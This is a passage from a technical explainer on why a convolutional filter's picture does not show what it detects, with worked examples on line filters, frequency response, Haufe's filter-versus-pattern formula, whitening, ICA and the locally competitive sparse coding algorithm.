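Kim and colleagues also didn't ask people to interpret the units. They could have shown volunteers an atom or a filter and asked them to predict where in a new chart it would respond. Sparse codes wouldn't necessarily do better on such a test. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) scored interpretability directly for units learned from the internal activity of the language model GPT-2, and LCA did significantly worse than a feedforward encoder with one hidden layer.

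The line units are still a good counterexample to the habit of inferring a unit's function from its picture. Someone who saw a red line in both pictures and predicted the same activation map for both would have been wrong. It doesn't matter here whether the penalty, the competition or some invisible difference in the weights made the maps differ, because a viewer can't see any of these in the pictures.

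## How can a filter that looks like a line respond to other fine detail?

A filter's response depends on both how well a patch matches the filter and how much contrast the patch has, so a high-contrast patch that matches poorly can get the same response as a faint patch that matches well. This may largely explain why the line filters in the chart experiment responded, as Kim and colleagues put it, "somewhat indiscriminately" to high-frequency areas, and only slightly more strongly where the image resembled the filter. A 3 × 3 filter behaves similarly and is small enough to check by hand.

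### Three inputs that tie at 6

The filter whose three rows are all (−1, 2, −1) looks like a bright vertical line with a dark line on either side. It is also the standard filter for finding such a line. Verbeek and van Vliet (1992), in *Line and Edge Detection by Symmetry Filters*, describe the usual method, which is to take a noise-free piece of line, subtract its mean, rescale it and slide it over the image. A 3 × 3 patch with a bright line down the middle gives this filter, apart from the scale.

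The table lists its responses to six patches on a dark background. "Match" is explained below.

| Patch | Contrast | Response | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical line in the middle column | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Single dot in the centre | 3 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Step edge, bright from the middle column rightwards | 2 | 6 | 0.5 |
| Flat area | none | 0 | undefined |
| Horizontal line | any | 0 | 0 |
| Diagonal line through the centre | any | 0 | 0 |

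The line covers the three weights of 2, which add up to 6. The dot covers one of them but is three times as bright, so it also gives 6. The edge covers the middle and right columns, so each row contributes 2 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 2, and the three rows add up to 6.

Because the weights add up to zero, subtracting the patch's mean brightness m from every pixel leaves the response unchanged. One can therefore write it as

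w · x = ‖w‖ × ‖x − m‖ × cos θ

where the double bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, the square root of the sum of their squares. ‖w‖ is fixed, here √18. ‖x − m‖ measures the patch's overall contrast. The cosine measures the match, and is 1 when the patch has exactly the filter's pattern and 0 when the two have nothing in common. For the line, the contrast term is √2 and the match is 1. For the dot and the edge, the contrast term is √8, twice as large, and the match is 0.5. The response is the product, so it can't show which of the two factors was large.

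The filter is still quite selective about orientation. A horizontal line gives 0 because each row of weights adds up to zero. A diagonal line through the centre meets one weight in each row, −1, 2 and −1, which also cancel. If the filter is one or two pixels off the diagonal, the response is 1 or −1 per unit of contrast, compared with 6 for the vertical line.

The filter is worse at rejecting dots and edges. Verbeek and van Vliet point out that a cut across a line in almost any direction shows an isolated bright point, and so does a cut across a dot. The two differ only in their extent along the line, and this filter covers just three pixels in that direction. A taller filter separates them better. With 16 rows, the height of the filters in the chart experiment, a line of contrast 1 gives a response of 32, and a dot needs a contrast of 16 to match it. But a taller filter also covers more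 of an edge, so an edge needs only twice the line's contrast to match it, whatever the filter's height. Charts contain many strong edges, around bars, letters and patches of colour.

### The filter as a high-pass filter

The frequency response of a filter gives the factor by which it multiplies each spatial frequency. To find it for one row of the line filter, let the brightness along the row follow the wave cos(ωn), where n counts pixels and ω is the angle by which the wave advances from one pixel to the next. The output is

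2cos(ωn) − cos(ω(n − 1)) − cos(ω(n + 1)) = (2 − 2cos ω) cos(ωn)

because the two outer cosines add up to 2cos ω cos(ωn). So the same wave comes out, multiplied by 2 − 2cos ω. At ω = 0, which is uniform brightness, the factor is 0. For a wave that repeats every 16 pixels it is about 0.15, for 8 pixels 0.59, for 4 pixels 2, and for the finest possible stripes, which alternate from pixel to pixel, 4. This is a high-pass filter, and Evans and Tabbara (2023), in *Solution Set for Homework #6*, label it as one in a course on signals, with all the signs reversed.

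Across the line, then, the filter favours any rapid change in brightness. Along the line it does the opposite, because it adds up three rows with equal weight. The factor in that direction is 1 + 2cos ω, which is largest for brightness that stays the same from row to row. When a filter applies one pattern across and another down, the two factors multiply, as Girod (2013) shows in *Linear Image Processing and Filtering*. The full response is

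(2 − 2cos ωₓ)(1 + 2cos ωᵧ)

with ωₓ for the horizontal direction and ωᵧ for the vertical. Horizontal stripes have ωₓ = 0, so the filter blocks them however fine they are. The Laplacian, another common filter, adds the two directions instead of multiplying them. Course notes from the Swedish university Chalmers give its response as 4 − 2cos ωₓ − 2cos ωᵧ, which lets through fine detail of every orientation.

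A line filter also responds to noise, which is another kind of fine detail. MIT's *Image Derivatives*, a chapter of a vision textbook, explains that the difference between neighbouring pixels is small in a clean image, while independent noise in the two pixels adds up. The noise in the difference has twice the variance of the noise in one pixel. The line filter's squared weights add up to 18, so independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 produces responses with a standard deviation of √18 ≈ 4.2. This is not far below the response of 6 to a line of contrast 1.

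### Magnitude and phase

The magnitude of a filter's frequency response is the factor by which the filter strengthens or weakens a wave, and the phase is how far it shifts the wave sideways. The line filter is symmetrical, so it leaves each wave in place or turns it upside down. For example, on a one-pixel checkerboard of +1 and −1, the formula gives 4 × (−1) = −4. The magnitude is 4 and the phase is half a cycle, so the filter responds negatively when centred on a bright square.

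The filter in Evans and Tabbara's exercise uses earlier samples instead of both neighbours. It has the same magnitude, 2 − 2cos ω, but delays the output by one sample. An edge filter such as (1, 0, −1)/2 shifts every wave by a quarter of a cycle, so it responds most where brightness changes fastest, not where it peaks. The MIT chapter shows that its magnitude is sin ω, so it gives zero for the pixel-by-pixel alternation that the line filter amplifies most. The Sobel filter has the same profile across the edge and also gives zero for this pattern, which someone who saw only a picture of an edge detector would probably not guess.

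The magnitude alone doesn't determine what kind of feature causes a large response. A single bright pixel contains all spatial frequencies in equal strength, and so, on average, does white noise. The two look different because the pixel's waves all peak in the same place. ImagePhaseCongruency's *Amplitude swapping*, a software demonstration, swaps the magnitudes of two photographs and keeps their phases. Each result generally looks like the photograph that supplied the phases, although with some textures it looks like the one that supplied the magnitudes. A plot of the line filter's magnitude can therefore show that the filter favours fine vertical detail, but not whether a response of 6 came from a line, a dot or an edge.

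### Why a threshold doesn't settle it

A threshold is useful when all the features in an image have similar contrast. At contrast 1, the dot gives 2, the edge 3 and the line 6, so a threshold of 4 keeps only the line. But a dot at contrast 3 and an edge at contrast 2 also give 6, so no threshold can separate them from the line. With a bias of −5, all three come out as 1.

The University of Edinburgh's *Line Detection*, a guide to filters of this kind, applies a filter for one-pixel lines to an image with lines five pixels wide, and the filter finds the edges of the lines instead. When the lines are thinned to a single pixel, the responses get stronger, and a threshold chosen for the thin lines removes every response to the thick ones. The same method works poorly on a photograph of a bridge. The photograph has few one-pixel lines, so the remaining responses are to edges, thick lines and noise.

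The neighbouring responses contain some of the missing information. As the filter slides across the line of contrast 1, it gives −3, 6 and −3. Across the edge of contrast 2, it gives −6, 6 and 0. The Edinburgh guide suggests using the low values on both sides to identify a true line. However, ReLU turns both sequences into 0, 6, 0, so a long vertical line and a long vertical edge produce identical activation maps. A later layer could distinguish them only by using other filters' outputs.

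Dividing each response by the patch's contrast would leave only the match, 1 for the line and 0.5 for the others, but an ordinary convolutional layer doesn't do this. Verbeek and van Vliet propose another remedy, which compares each patch with a copy of itself turned by 180 degrees. A line looks the same after the turn and gives a positive score, while an edge is reversed and gives a negative one. Leaving out the centre pixel prevents a response to single dots. The method still responds to squares, circles and chessboards, though, because they are symmetrical too. Because it multiplies pixels with each other, no single set of weights can compute the same score.

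### When two different filters give the same map

Kim and colleagues' red-line and blue-line filters gave almost identical maps, which is a question about two filters and not one. Call them w₁ and w₂, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the images, a table with the covariance of every pair of pixel values. A response is a weighted sum of pixel values, so the covariance of two responses is the sum, over all pairs of pixel values, of the two weights times the covariance of the pair. In matrix notation this is w₁ᵀΣw₂, where the ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

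corr = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √((w₁ᵀΣw₁)(w₂ᵀΣw₂))

In real images, Σ is far from a multiple of the identity matrix. If it were one, meaning that pixel values were uncorrelated and had equal variance, it would cancel out of the formula and leave the cosine similarity of the weights, which is roughly what a person judges when comparing two pictures.

Suppose two filters have the same spatial shape v, but one has weights only in the red channel and the other only in the blue. Written as lists, they are (v, 0) and (0, v). No entry is non-zero in both lists, so their cosine similarity is 0. Suppose also that red and blue have the same covariance matrix C, and that the covariance between the channels is 0.95 C. The covariance of the two responses is 0.95 vᵀCv and the variance of each is vᵀCv, so the responses correlate at 0.95. The factor vᵀCv cancels out, so this holds for lines, edges or any other pattern.

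Something like this may explain the two maps from the chart experiment, but nobody has tested it. The relevant correlation is the one between colour channels in the fine detail that the filters pass, and the 0.95 is only an illustration. The charts' black lettering would raise this correlation, and their coloured lines would lower it. The assumption that the channels have the same covariance has some support for photographs. *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues, 2022) uses a model in which the variance at each frequency is the same in every colour channel. But that model leaves out the covariance between channels, and charts may differ from photographs. The two filters in the experiment may also have differed slightly in shape. Computing Σ from the 1,000 charts and putting the two sets of weights into the formula would settle most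 of these questions.

Even at a correlation of 0.95, the two responses still carry the colour information, though their maps look the same to a person who views them side by side. If the responses have equal variance, the standard deviation of their difference is about a third of that of either response. A later layer could subtract one map from the other and recover whether a line was red or blue.

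The formula also allows the reverse, that filters which look almost the same can respond differently. For example, the filters (1, −1) and (1, −0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.994 and would be hard to tell apart in print. On two neighbouring pixels with equal variance and a correlation of 0.99, however, the filters' responses correlate at only 0.54. The weights of the second filter don't quite cancel, so it also responds to overall brightness, which varies much more than the difference between the pixels.

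### Do whole networks rely on fine detail?

A separate claim, often mentioned with this one, is that whole networks use high-frequency content to classify images. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, then split test images into low- and high-frequency parts by cutting the Fourier transform at a chosen radius. For some images, the network classified the high-frequency part correctly, although it looks almost black to people, and misclassified the low-frequency part, which looks nearly the same as the original.

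These cases are striking but not typical. Wang (2020), in an article with the same title, reports about 600 such images, compared with 10,000 images in the CIFAR-10 test set. Wang also argues that networks have no built-in tendency towards high frequencies, but that nothing in the training stops a network from using high frequencies when they help to predict the label.

Another experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that low frequencies matter more. They trained networks on either the low or the high frequencies of images, then tested them on the complete originals. The networks trained on low frequencies were 62% to 77% accurate, depending on the radius. Those trained on high frequencies were only 9% to 20% accurate, where guessing would give 10%, although they had learned their training images almost perfectly. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a blurred picture resembles the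 original much more than its faint outlines do. Still, it shows that what a network learns from high frequencies alone is of little use on ordinary images.

Later work makes the answer depend on the training images. Godfrey and colleagues analysed a network with a single linear layer and a penalty λ on large weights. If τ is the variance of the training images at some frequency, the penalty shrinks the network's weight at that frequency by the factor

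τ / (λ + τ)

With λ = 1, a frequency with variance 100 keeps 99% of its weight and one with variance 0.01 keeps about 1%. Since photographs vary most at low frequencies, networks trained on them should be most sensitive there. Measurements on several nonlinear networks broadly agreed with this prediction, and training on images without their low frequencies moved the sensitivity towards the middle of the range. The prediction could fail for networks with residual connections, which let signals skip layers, and ResNet-18, the network in the 2019 experiment, is one of these.

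Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, seem to find the opposite. They computed tiny changes to images that make a network misclassify them. In all their networks, these changes had little power at the lowest frequencies and more towards the high ones. Part of the disagreement may arise because Shao and colleagues add up the power of all the waves at a given frequency, while Godfrey and colleagues average it. There are many more waves at high frequencies than at low ones, so a network could be less sensitive to each high-frequency wave and still be easiest to fool with a large number of them.

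Shao and colleagues also tested whether this reliance makes networks fragile. Networks trained to imitate activity in higher areas of the human visual cortex were harder to fool and relied less on the highest frequencies. But when they pushed ordinary networks directly towards low frequencies, the shift was much larger and the gains were only modest. Pushing networks towards the middle band that people use to recognise objects did not help and sometimes did harm. Wang reports a similar result for filters. Networks trained to resist attempts to fool them had smoother filters, which pass less fine detail, but smoothing an ordinary network's filters made it only marginally more robust.

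The features a network relies on also depend on its task. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, suppressed shape, texture or colour in images and found that convolutional networks for everyday photographs rely mainly on local shape. Those for satellite images relied more on texture, and those for medical images more on colour. Detectors of forged images need fine detail because most traces of forgery lie there, and *Frequency Bias Matters* (2025) reports that they lose accuracy as more high frequencies are removed. Earlier work cited in *Beyond Compression* (2026) found that self-attention, which vision transformers use to combine information from across the image, weakens high frequencies more and more with depth.

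The shape of a single filter doesn't show which features a network uses to classify images, and neither does its first layer as a whole. A high-pass filter weakens slow changes in brightness but seldom removes them. The MIT chapter gives an example with the brightness values 1, 1, 2, 2, 0, where the differences between neighbours are enough to recover the whole sequence except for its average. Later layers can add such differences back together, so a network whose first filters all favour fine detail can still classify by coarse shape.

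## Does the picture of a filter show the pattern it detects?

In general it doesn't, because some of a filter's weights are there to cancel other things in the data. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with only two sensors on a head. The first picks up a brain signal s plus a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat. The second picks up only the disturbance:

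x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Subtracting the second reading from the first leaves exactly s, so the best filter is (1, −1). Its two weights are equal in size, even though the second sensor contains none of the signal. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

A different list of numbers, (1, 0), describes how the signal affects the sensors. When s rises by 1, the first reading rises by 1 and the second stays the same. Neuroimaging researchers call this list the signal's pattern. It has the same role as an atom, because multiplying it by s gives the signal's contribution to the data.

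### A useless sensor with the larger weight

In another of their examples, a classifier has to tell two mental states apart, such as imagining a movement of the left hand or the right. The first sensor reads 1.5 on average in one state and −1.5 in the other. The second averages 0 in both, so it is useless on its own. Both readings contain noise, with variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. The table shows how well three filters track the state.

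| Weights on the two sensors | Correlation with the state |
|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.83 |
| (0, 1) | 0.04 |
| (1, 2) | 0.92 |

The best filter gives the useless sensor twice the weight of the useful one. Because the covariance is negative, the noise in one sensor tends to be high when the noise in the other is low, and adding the two readings cancels part of it. With weights of 1 and 2, the states still differ by 3 on average, but the noise variance falls from 1.02 to

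1.02 + 4 × 0.15 − 4 × 0.30 = 0.42

The pattern is again proportional to (1, 0), since only the first sensor changes with the state.

### From a filter to its pattern

For linear filters, Haufe and colleagues derive a formula that recovers the patterns:

A = Σₓ W Σŝ⁻¹

Here each column of W is a filter, and the same column of A is its pattern. Σₓ is the covariance matrix of the data, and Σŝ is the covariance matrix of the filters' responses. Multiplying by the inverse of Σŝ corrects for responses that overlap. With a single filter w, it just means dividing by the variance of the response, so the pattern p is

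p = Σₓw / (wᵀΣₓw)

The numerator contains each sensor's covariance with the response, so each entry of p is the slope of a regression line, which is the average change in that sensor's reading when the response rises by 1.

In the classifier example, the difference between the states adds 1.5² = 2.25 to the variance of the first sensor, making it 3.27. The first entry of Σₓw is then 3.27 − 2 × 0.30 = 2.67, and the second is −0.30 + 2 × 0.15 = 0. Dividing both entries by the variance of the response, also 2.67, gives (1, 0).

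A filter has the same shape as its pattern when multiplying it by Σₓ changes only its length. This is true of every filter if the sensors are uncorrelated and have equal variance, which almost never happens in brain recordings or photographs. When the sensors are correlated, it is still true of filters that are eigenvectors of Σₓ, which are the principal components.

Haufe and colleagues tested the formula on simulated recordings from an 8 × 8 grid of sensors. The signal was in the two left-hand corners, and a much stronger disturbance was in the two upper corners. They trained three classifiers on each of 100 data sets. The classifiers' filters correlated with the true pattern at only 0.44 to 0.76, while the patterns computed from those filters reached 0.96 to 0.99. The filters had large weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. One classifier was trained with a penalty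 that set most weights to zero, but its filter still correlated with the true pattern at only 0.65.

The formula can't correct for a poor filter, because any noise left in the response also gets into the pattern. If two brain processes usually occur together, the pattern for one will also include the other.

The data also affect how misleading the weights are. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, reply to Haufe and colleagues with a less artificial test. They added signals of known strength to recordings from electrodes inside a patient's brain, then ranked the electrodes by weight. Electrodes without a signal sometimes ranked too high when the signal was weak, but not when it was strong, and they seldom reached the top ten. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda conclude that weights can be trusted in some cases, though it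 is hard to know which. Weights are probably harder to trust for photographs, because neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated and the fine detail that a line filter detects is only a small part of the variation in brightness.

### The dark flanks of a line filter

To find the pattern of the 3 × 3 line filter, whose rows are (−1, 2, −1), suppose that all pixels have a variance of 1, that neighbours correlate at 0.9, and that pixels two apart correlate at 0.81. For a single row, the covariances with the response are

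outer pixels: −1 + 2 × 0.9 − 0.81 = −0.01

centre pixel: 2 − 2 × 0.9 = 0.2

So the pattern is proportional to (−0.01, 0.2, −0.01), a bright line on a neutral background, with almost none of the filter's dark flanks. Like the second sensor in the heartbeat example, the outer pixels measure something the filter has to subtract, here the brightness the line shares with its surroundings.

The filter's picture, including its dark flanks, shows the patch that gives the largest response among all patches of the same contrast. The pattern instead describes what tends to be in the image when the response is high. Because the pattern is only an average, it can look like a line even if dots and edges cause many of the responses.

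This complicates the comparison on charts, where Kim and colleagues matched filters with atoms by eye. An atom has the role of a pattern, so it should be compared with a filter's pattern rather than with the filter itself. The pixels of charts are surely correlated, so a filter that looks just like an atom will usually have a pattern that looks different.

### Whitening

Whitening removes the correlations that make a filter differ from its pattern. The method is to find the principal components of the images and divide each one by √λ, where λ is its variance, so that all of them have a variance of 1.

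Two pixels are enough to see the effect. If each has a variance of 1 and they correlate at 0.9, the components are their sum and their difference. Scaled to length 1, these have variances of 1.9 and 0.1. Dividing by √1.9 ≈ 1.38 and √0.1 ≈ 0.32 strengthens the difference more than fourfold relative to the sum. Converting the result back into pixels gives

x₁′ = 1.94x₁ − 1.22x₂

x₂′ = 1.94x₂ − 1.22x₁

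Each new pixel is a multiple of the old one minus a multiple of its neighbour. The new pixels are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. This procedure is called ZCA whitening, and on a whole patch it subtracts part of the surroundings from every pixel. In photographs, components with high spatial frequencies have small variances, so whitening brings out edges and texture. Olshausen and Field did much the same when they multiplied each component's amplitude by its frequency.

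Any rotation of whitened data is also white, so whitening alone doesn't determine a set of filters. ICA uses the rotation that makes the responses as independent of each other as possible.

### One shape, three pictures

Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters*, ran ICA on 17,595 patches of 12 × 12 pixels from four pictures of trees and leaves. They assumed that each patch x is a sum of atoms, which they call basis functions, with coefficients s:

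x = As

They then looked for the filters, the rows of W, that recover the coefficients, s = Wx. The atoms are the columns of A. With 144 pixels and 144 atoms, both tables are square, so W is the inverse of A. Haufe and colleagues' formula gives the same atoms in this case.

Since WA is the identity matrix, each atom produces a response of 1 in its own filter and 0 in the other 143. Each filter must therefore be perpendicular to the other 143 atoms, which leaves only one possible direction for it in a 144-dimensional space. The filter's own atom determines only its length and sign. The other atoms determine its entire shape, which is all the picture shows.

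The filters and atoms looked different. Most of the filters were small and oriented, with a lot of fine detail. The atoms spread over more of the patch and looked like edges in a photograph. With principal components, filters and atoms were the same apart from their scale. They also looked the same when Bell and Sejnowski whitened the patches first, because W is then close to a rotation, and the inverse of a rotation is its transpose.

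Let v be the shape that ICA learns on whitened patches, and let Z be the ZCA whitening matrix. For the original images, the filter is Zv and the atom is Z⁻¹v. The filter is a whitened version of v and the atom is a blurred one, so whitening the atom twice gives the filter. If the images follow the 1/f² law for power, each whitening multiplies amplitudes by f, and doing it twice multiplies them by f². Detail at ten times the frequency is therefore amplified a hundred times more. *Independent Component Analysis* (Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja, 2001) describes the same relation in reverse, with atoms as smoothed versions of the filters.

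Brain recordings show a similar contrast. Haufe and colleagues extracted five rhythms from 59 electrodes on the scalp of a resting person. The filters varied abruptly from electrode to electrode, while the patterns were smooth. When the researchers fitted a single source of current in the brain to each, the correlations were 0.96 to 0.98 for the patterns but only 0.27 to 0.56 for the filters.

A published picture of ICA features can therefore show a filter, an atom or the shape in between, and these differ in how fine they look. When Bell and Sejnowski ran their algorithm on Olshausen and Field's whitened images, their atoms became small Gabor-like patches similar to those in the 1996 dictionary, so part of the earlier difference between the two sets of atoms came from how the images were prepared.

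### Why an overcomplete dictionary has no inverse

With more atoms than pixels, no W recovers every coefficient. In the earlier example with two pixels, the atoms were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). The filter for the third atom would have to give 1 for that atom and 0 for the other two. But a filter that gives 0 for (1, 0) has a first weight of 0, and one that gives 0 for (0, 1) has a second weight of 0. With both weights at 0, the filter gives 0 for every input, including the third atom.

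Bell and Sejnowski note that Olshausen and Field's dictionary, unlike theirs, generally can't be inverted, so it is hard to say which filters belong to its atoms. They don't consider this a flaw, because a nervous system doesn't have to use an invertible code.

### Are all ICA filters high-pass?

Martín-Clemente and Hornillo-Mellado, in *Contributions to ICA of Natural Images*, argue that they are, and that this is the reason the atoms look like edges. They analyse FastICA, a popular ICA algorithm, in the version that maximises kurtosis. Let e₁, e₂ and so on be the principal components, λ₁, λ₂ and so on their variances, and v₁, v₂ and so on the weights of the whitened shape v along them. The filter for the original images is then proportional to

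(v₁/√λ₁)e₁ + (v₂/√λ₂)e₂ + (v₃/√λ₃)e₃ + …

No weight in v can exceed 1, because v has length 1, but the factor 1/√λ becomes very large for components with little variance, so they dominate the filter's sum. In photographs, these are the components with high spatial frequencies. The atom's formula uses the factor √λ instead, which favours coarse structure. If one component has 10,000 times the variance of another, its factor is 100 times smaller than the other's in the filter and 100 times larger in the atom.

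They then argue that high-pass filtering leaves little but the edges, which makes the responses sparse. Maximising kurtosis therefore favours filters with one very large response, or spike. On the patch that causes the spike, the other filters respond much less, so that filter's atom times its coefficient nearly equals the patch. The atom is therefore roughly a scaled copy of one patch that contained an edge.

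Two experiments used 12 × 12 patches, one with 1,764 patches from a single picture and the other with 24,000 patches from scenes with trees and bushes. The filters were high-pass in both experiments, but the atoms were very different from one experiment to the other. In the second, the atoms visibly contained branches and leaves from the photographs.

The claim about the filters doesn't depend on kurtosis. The factor 1/√λ comes from the whitening, so even a random v would usually give a high-pass filter. The main exceptions are shapes made almost entirely of strong components, such as a filter for average brightness.

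High-pass filtering can't explain the edges. ZCA filters are also high-pass, but each is a single pixel with a surround of the opposite sign, and the corresponding atoms are blurred spots. It doesn't explain all the sparseness either. In Bell and Sejnowski's experiment, the responses had an average kurtosis of 4.5 for ZCA filters and 10.04 for ICA filters.

### Spikes and too few patches

The copied patches, by contrast, do depend on kurtosis, as a rough calculation shows. A whitened patch has 144 numbers with a variance of 1 each, so its typical length is √144 = 12. If a filter is a copy of this patch scaled to length 1, its response to the patch is 12, and 12⁴ is 20,736. Averaged over 1,764 patches, this one response adds almost 12 to the mean fourth power, which is 3 for a bell curve. Copying a single patch can therefore score about as well as finding a real regularity. With 24,000 patches,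 the same response adds only 0.9, but a patch with twice the typical contrast still adds about 14.

Other measures are less sensitive to outliers than kurtosis. A common alternative, the logarithm of the hyperbolic cosine, grows roughly in proportion to the size of the response, so one response of 12 among 1,764 patches adds less than 0.01 to the average. Hyvärinen and colleagues therefore advise against kurtosis for data with long tails or outliers. Martín-Clemente and Hornillo-Mellado know that kurtosis is sensitive to outliers but don't consider this a problem, because they want a sparse description of the images.

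A gentler measure doesn't help if data are very scarce. Hyvärinen and colleagues call the problem overlearning and demonstrate it with three artificial signals of 500 samples each, which they combined into 500 mixtures. When they first reduced the mixtures to three principal components, ICA recovered the signals. When they kept 400 components, both FastICA and Bell and Sejnowski's algorithm produced isolated spikes. Särelä and Vigário (2003) add in *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA* that noisy data can also cause spikes. They also describe a kind of overlearning that is harder to eliminate, in which signals with a 1/f power spectrum produce broad bumps. That problem seems to arise when successive samples resemble each other, so it needn't affect patches taken from random places.

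It is hard to say in advance how many patches are enough. Ricci and colleagues proved that FastICA needs on the order of d⁴ samples to find one hidden direction in artificial data with d dimensions. For 12 × 12 patches, d⁴ is about 430 million. Real photographs are easier, perhaps because their responses have long tails. On ImageNet patches, FastICA made no progress with 2d samples but succeeded with 2d², which would be about 41,000 for 12 × 12 patches. Martín-Clemente and Hornillo-Mellado used fewer than that in both of their experiments, though the second may have used nearly enough.

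Edge-shaped atoms also appear without using kurtosis. Hyvärinen and colleagues took 10,000 patches of 16 × 16 pixels, kept 160 principal components and ran FastICA with the gentler measure. The atoms were localised edges and bars that Gabor functions fitted very well. Copying patches can produce atoms that look like edges, but it isn't the usual reason for them. Discarding the weakest components also makes the filters less extreme, because those components have the largest factors 1/√λ.

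### Filters and patterns in deep networks

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, extended the argument to deep networks. They start from the same filter (1, −1) and examine how it changes with the data. If the disturbance affects the sensors in a different proportion, the filter has to turn to stay perpendicular to it. If the signal's pattern changes instead, only the filter's length and sign change. When the only disturbance is noise of equal strength in all directions, there is no particular direction to cancel, and the best filter points in the direction of the signal. One has to measure which of these situations applies to a trained network.

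The researchers tested this in VGG-16, a network trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they estimated the part of the input that its response accounts for, subtracted that part, and checked how well a weighted sum of the remainder could still predict the response. If the estimate is good, the weighted sum should no longer predict it. In the first layer, subtracting estimates based on the filters removed some of the information about the response, so filters and patterns resemble each other somewhat there. In higher layers, the filters did little better than random directions. Patterns computed from covariances removed much more of the information at every depth.

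This is good evidence that filters and patterns differ in deep layers, but weaker evidence that the patterns are right, because the covariance formula gives a p that leaves the remainder uncorrelated with the response, and the test measures almost exactly that.

The resemblance in the first layer is a little surprising, since its inputs are raw pixels, which are strongly correlated. It may arise because VGG-16's filters are only 3 × 3 pixels. A filter that mostly averages brightness or colour over such a small area is close to the strongest principal component, and for that component the filter matches the pattern it detects.

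ReLU sets negative responses to zero, so a unit's weights only have to cancel the disturbances that occur when the response is positive. Kindermans and colleagues therefore compute one pattern from the inputs with positive responses and another from the rest. Their method, PatternNet, traces a unit's response back to the image by using the patterns in place of the weights at each layer.

They also ran a test that doesn't assume the answer. A related method, PatternAttribution, maps the areas that matter most to the network's decision. They blanked out 9 × 9 pixel squares in order of importance and recorded how quickly the network's confidence in its original answer fell. Maps based on separate patterns for positive and negative responses caused by far the fastest drop. But maps based on a single pattern per unit, computed with the formula from neuroimaging, did worse than maps based on the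 plain filters. The formula is exact for a linear model, but it misses too much in a network with many layers of ReLU units.

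## What changes when atoms compete to explain an image?

When atoms compete, a unit's response depends on both how well its own atom matches the patch and how well the other atoms describe it. Paiton and colleagues found that such a unit responds strongly to fewer natural patches than a plain filter with the same weights, and that those patches look more like the atom. But competition may make the code as a whole less stable than the pixels, because a slight change in the image can move activity from one atom to another.

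### How LCA finds the coefficients

Christopher Rozell and colleagues published the locally competitive algorithm in 2008, and it is still in use. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026), for instance, describes running it on a chip designed to imitate networks of neurons.

Each atom φₖ, scaled to length 1, has a unit with two numbers. One is an internal value uₖ, comparable to the voltage across a neuron's membrane. The other is the output aₖ, which is the atom's coefficient. Both start at zero, and the computer then makes many small updates:

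change in uₖ ∝ φₖ · x − Σ (φₖ · φₙ) aₙ − uₖ

The sum runs over all the other atoms n.

The first term is the feedforward drive, the dot product of the atom with the image x. For all atoms together it is Φᵀx, the output of a layer whose filters are the atoms. Kim and colleagues describe it as "charging up" the unit.

The second term is inhibition. The dot product φₖ · φₙ measures the overlap between two atoms, and is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. An atom is therefore inhibited most by atoms that are similar to it and very active. The third term is a leak, which pulls the internal value uₖ back towards zero. Without it, uₖ would keep growing as long as the drive exceeded the inhibition.

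After each update, a threshold converts the internal value into the output:

aₖ = uₖ − λ if uₖ is above λ, and 0 otherwise

A unit below the threshold doesn't inhibit any others. The original algorithm also allows negative coefficients, but Paiton and colleagues leave them out, as do the examples below.

Paiton (2019), in *Analysis and applications of the Locally Competitive Algorithm*, derives these rules from the slope of the sparse coding formula, the squared error plus the penalty, so that the network settles where this total is smallest. The λ in the threshold is the same λ that sets how heavily each coefficient is penalized.

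Once the values stop changing, the update rule can be rearranged as

uₖ = aₖ + φₖ · (x − Φa)

where x − Φa is the part of the image that the active atoms haven't reconstructed. For an active atom, uₖ = aₖ + λ, so its dot product with this remainder is exactly λ. For a silent atom, it is λ or less. So an atom can match the image well and still be silent, if the other atoms have left too little for it to add.

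### Two atoms with an overlap of 0.8

Suppose two atoms have an overlap of 0.8, the threshold is 0.1, and the input is an exact copy of the first atom. The drives are then 1 and 0.8. A plain filter bank with the same threshold subtracts 0.1 from each and gives (0.9, 0.7). Someone reading these outputs would conclude that the image contained both patterns.

LCA gives (0.9, 0). The table shows the steps if each update moves the internal values halfway to their targets. Each target is the drive minus the current inhibition.

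| Update | First coefficient | Second coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 0.01 |
| Settled | 0.90 | 0 |

The second unit becomes active at first because neither unit has inhibited the other yet. It declines as the first unit's activity grows, and falls below the threshold on the twenty-first update. Its internal value settles at 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.08. This equals the second atom's dot product with the unexplained part of the image. The first atom has a coefficient of 0.9, so a tenth of that atom is left unexplained, and the dot product is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.

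The sparse coding formula also gives a lower total for this answer than for the filter bank's outputs. For (0.9, 0), half the squared error is 0.005 and the penalty is 0.09, a total of 0.095. Using the filter bank's outputs as coefficients would give 0.354, because the reconstruction would contain far too much of the pattern the two atoms share.

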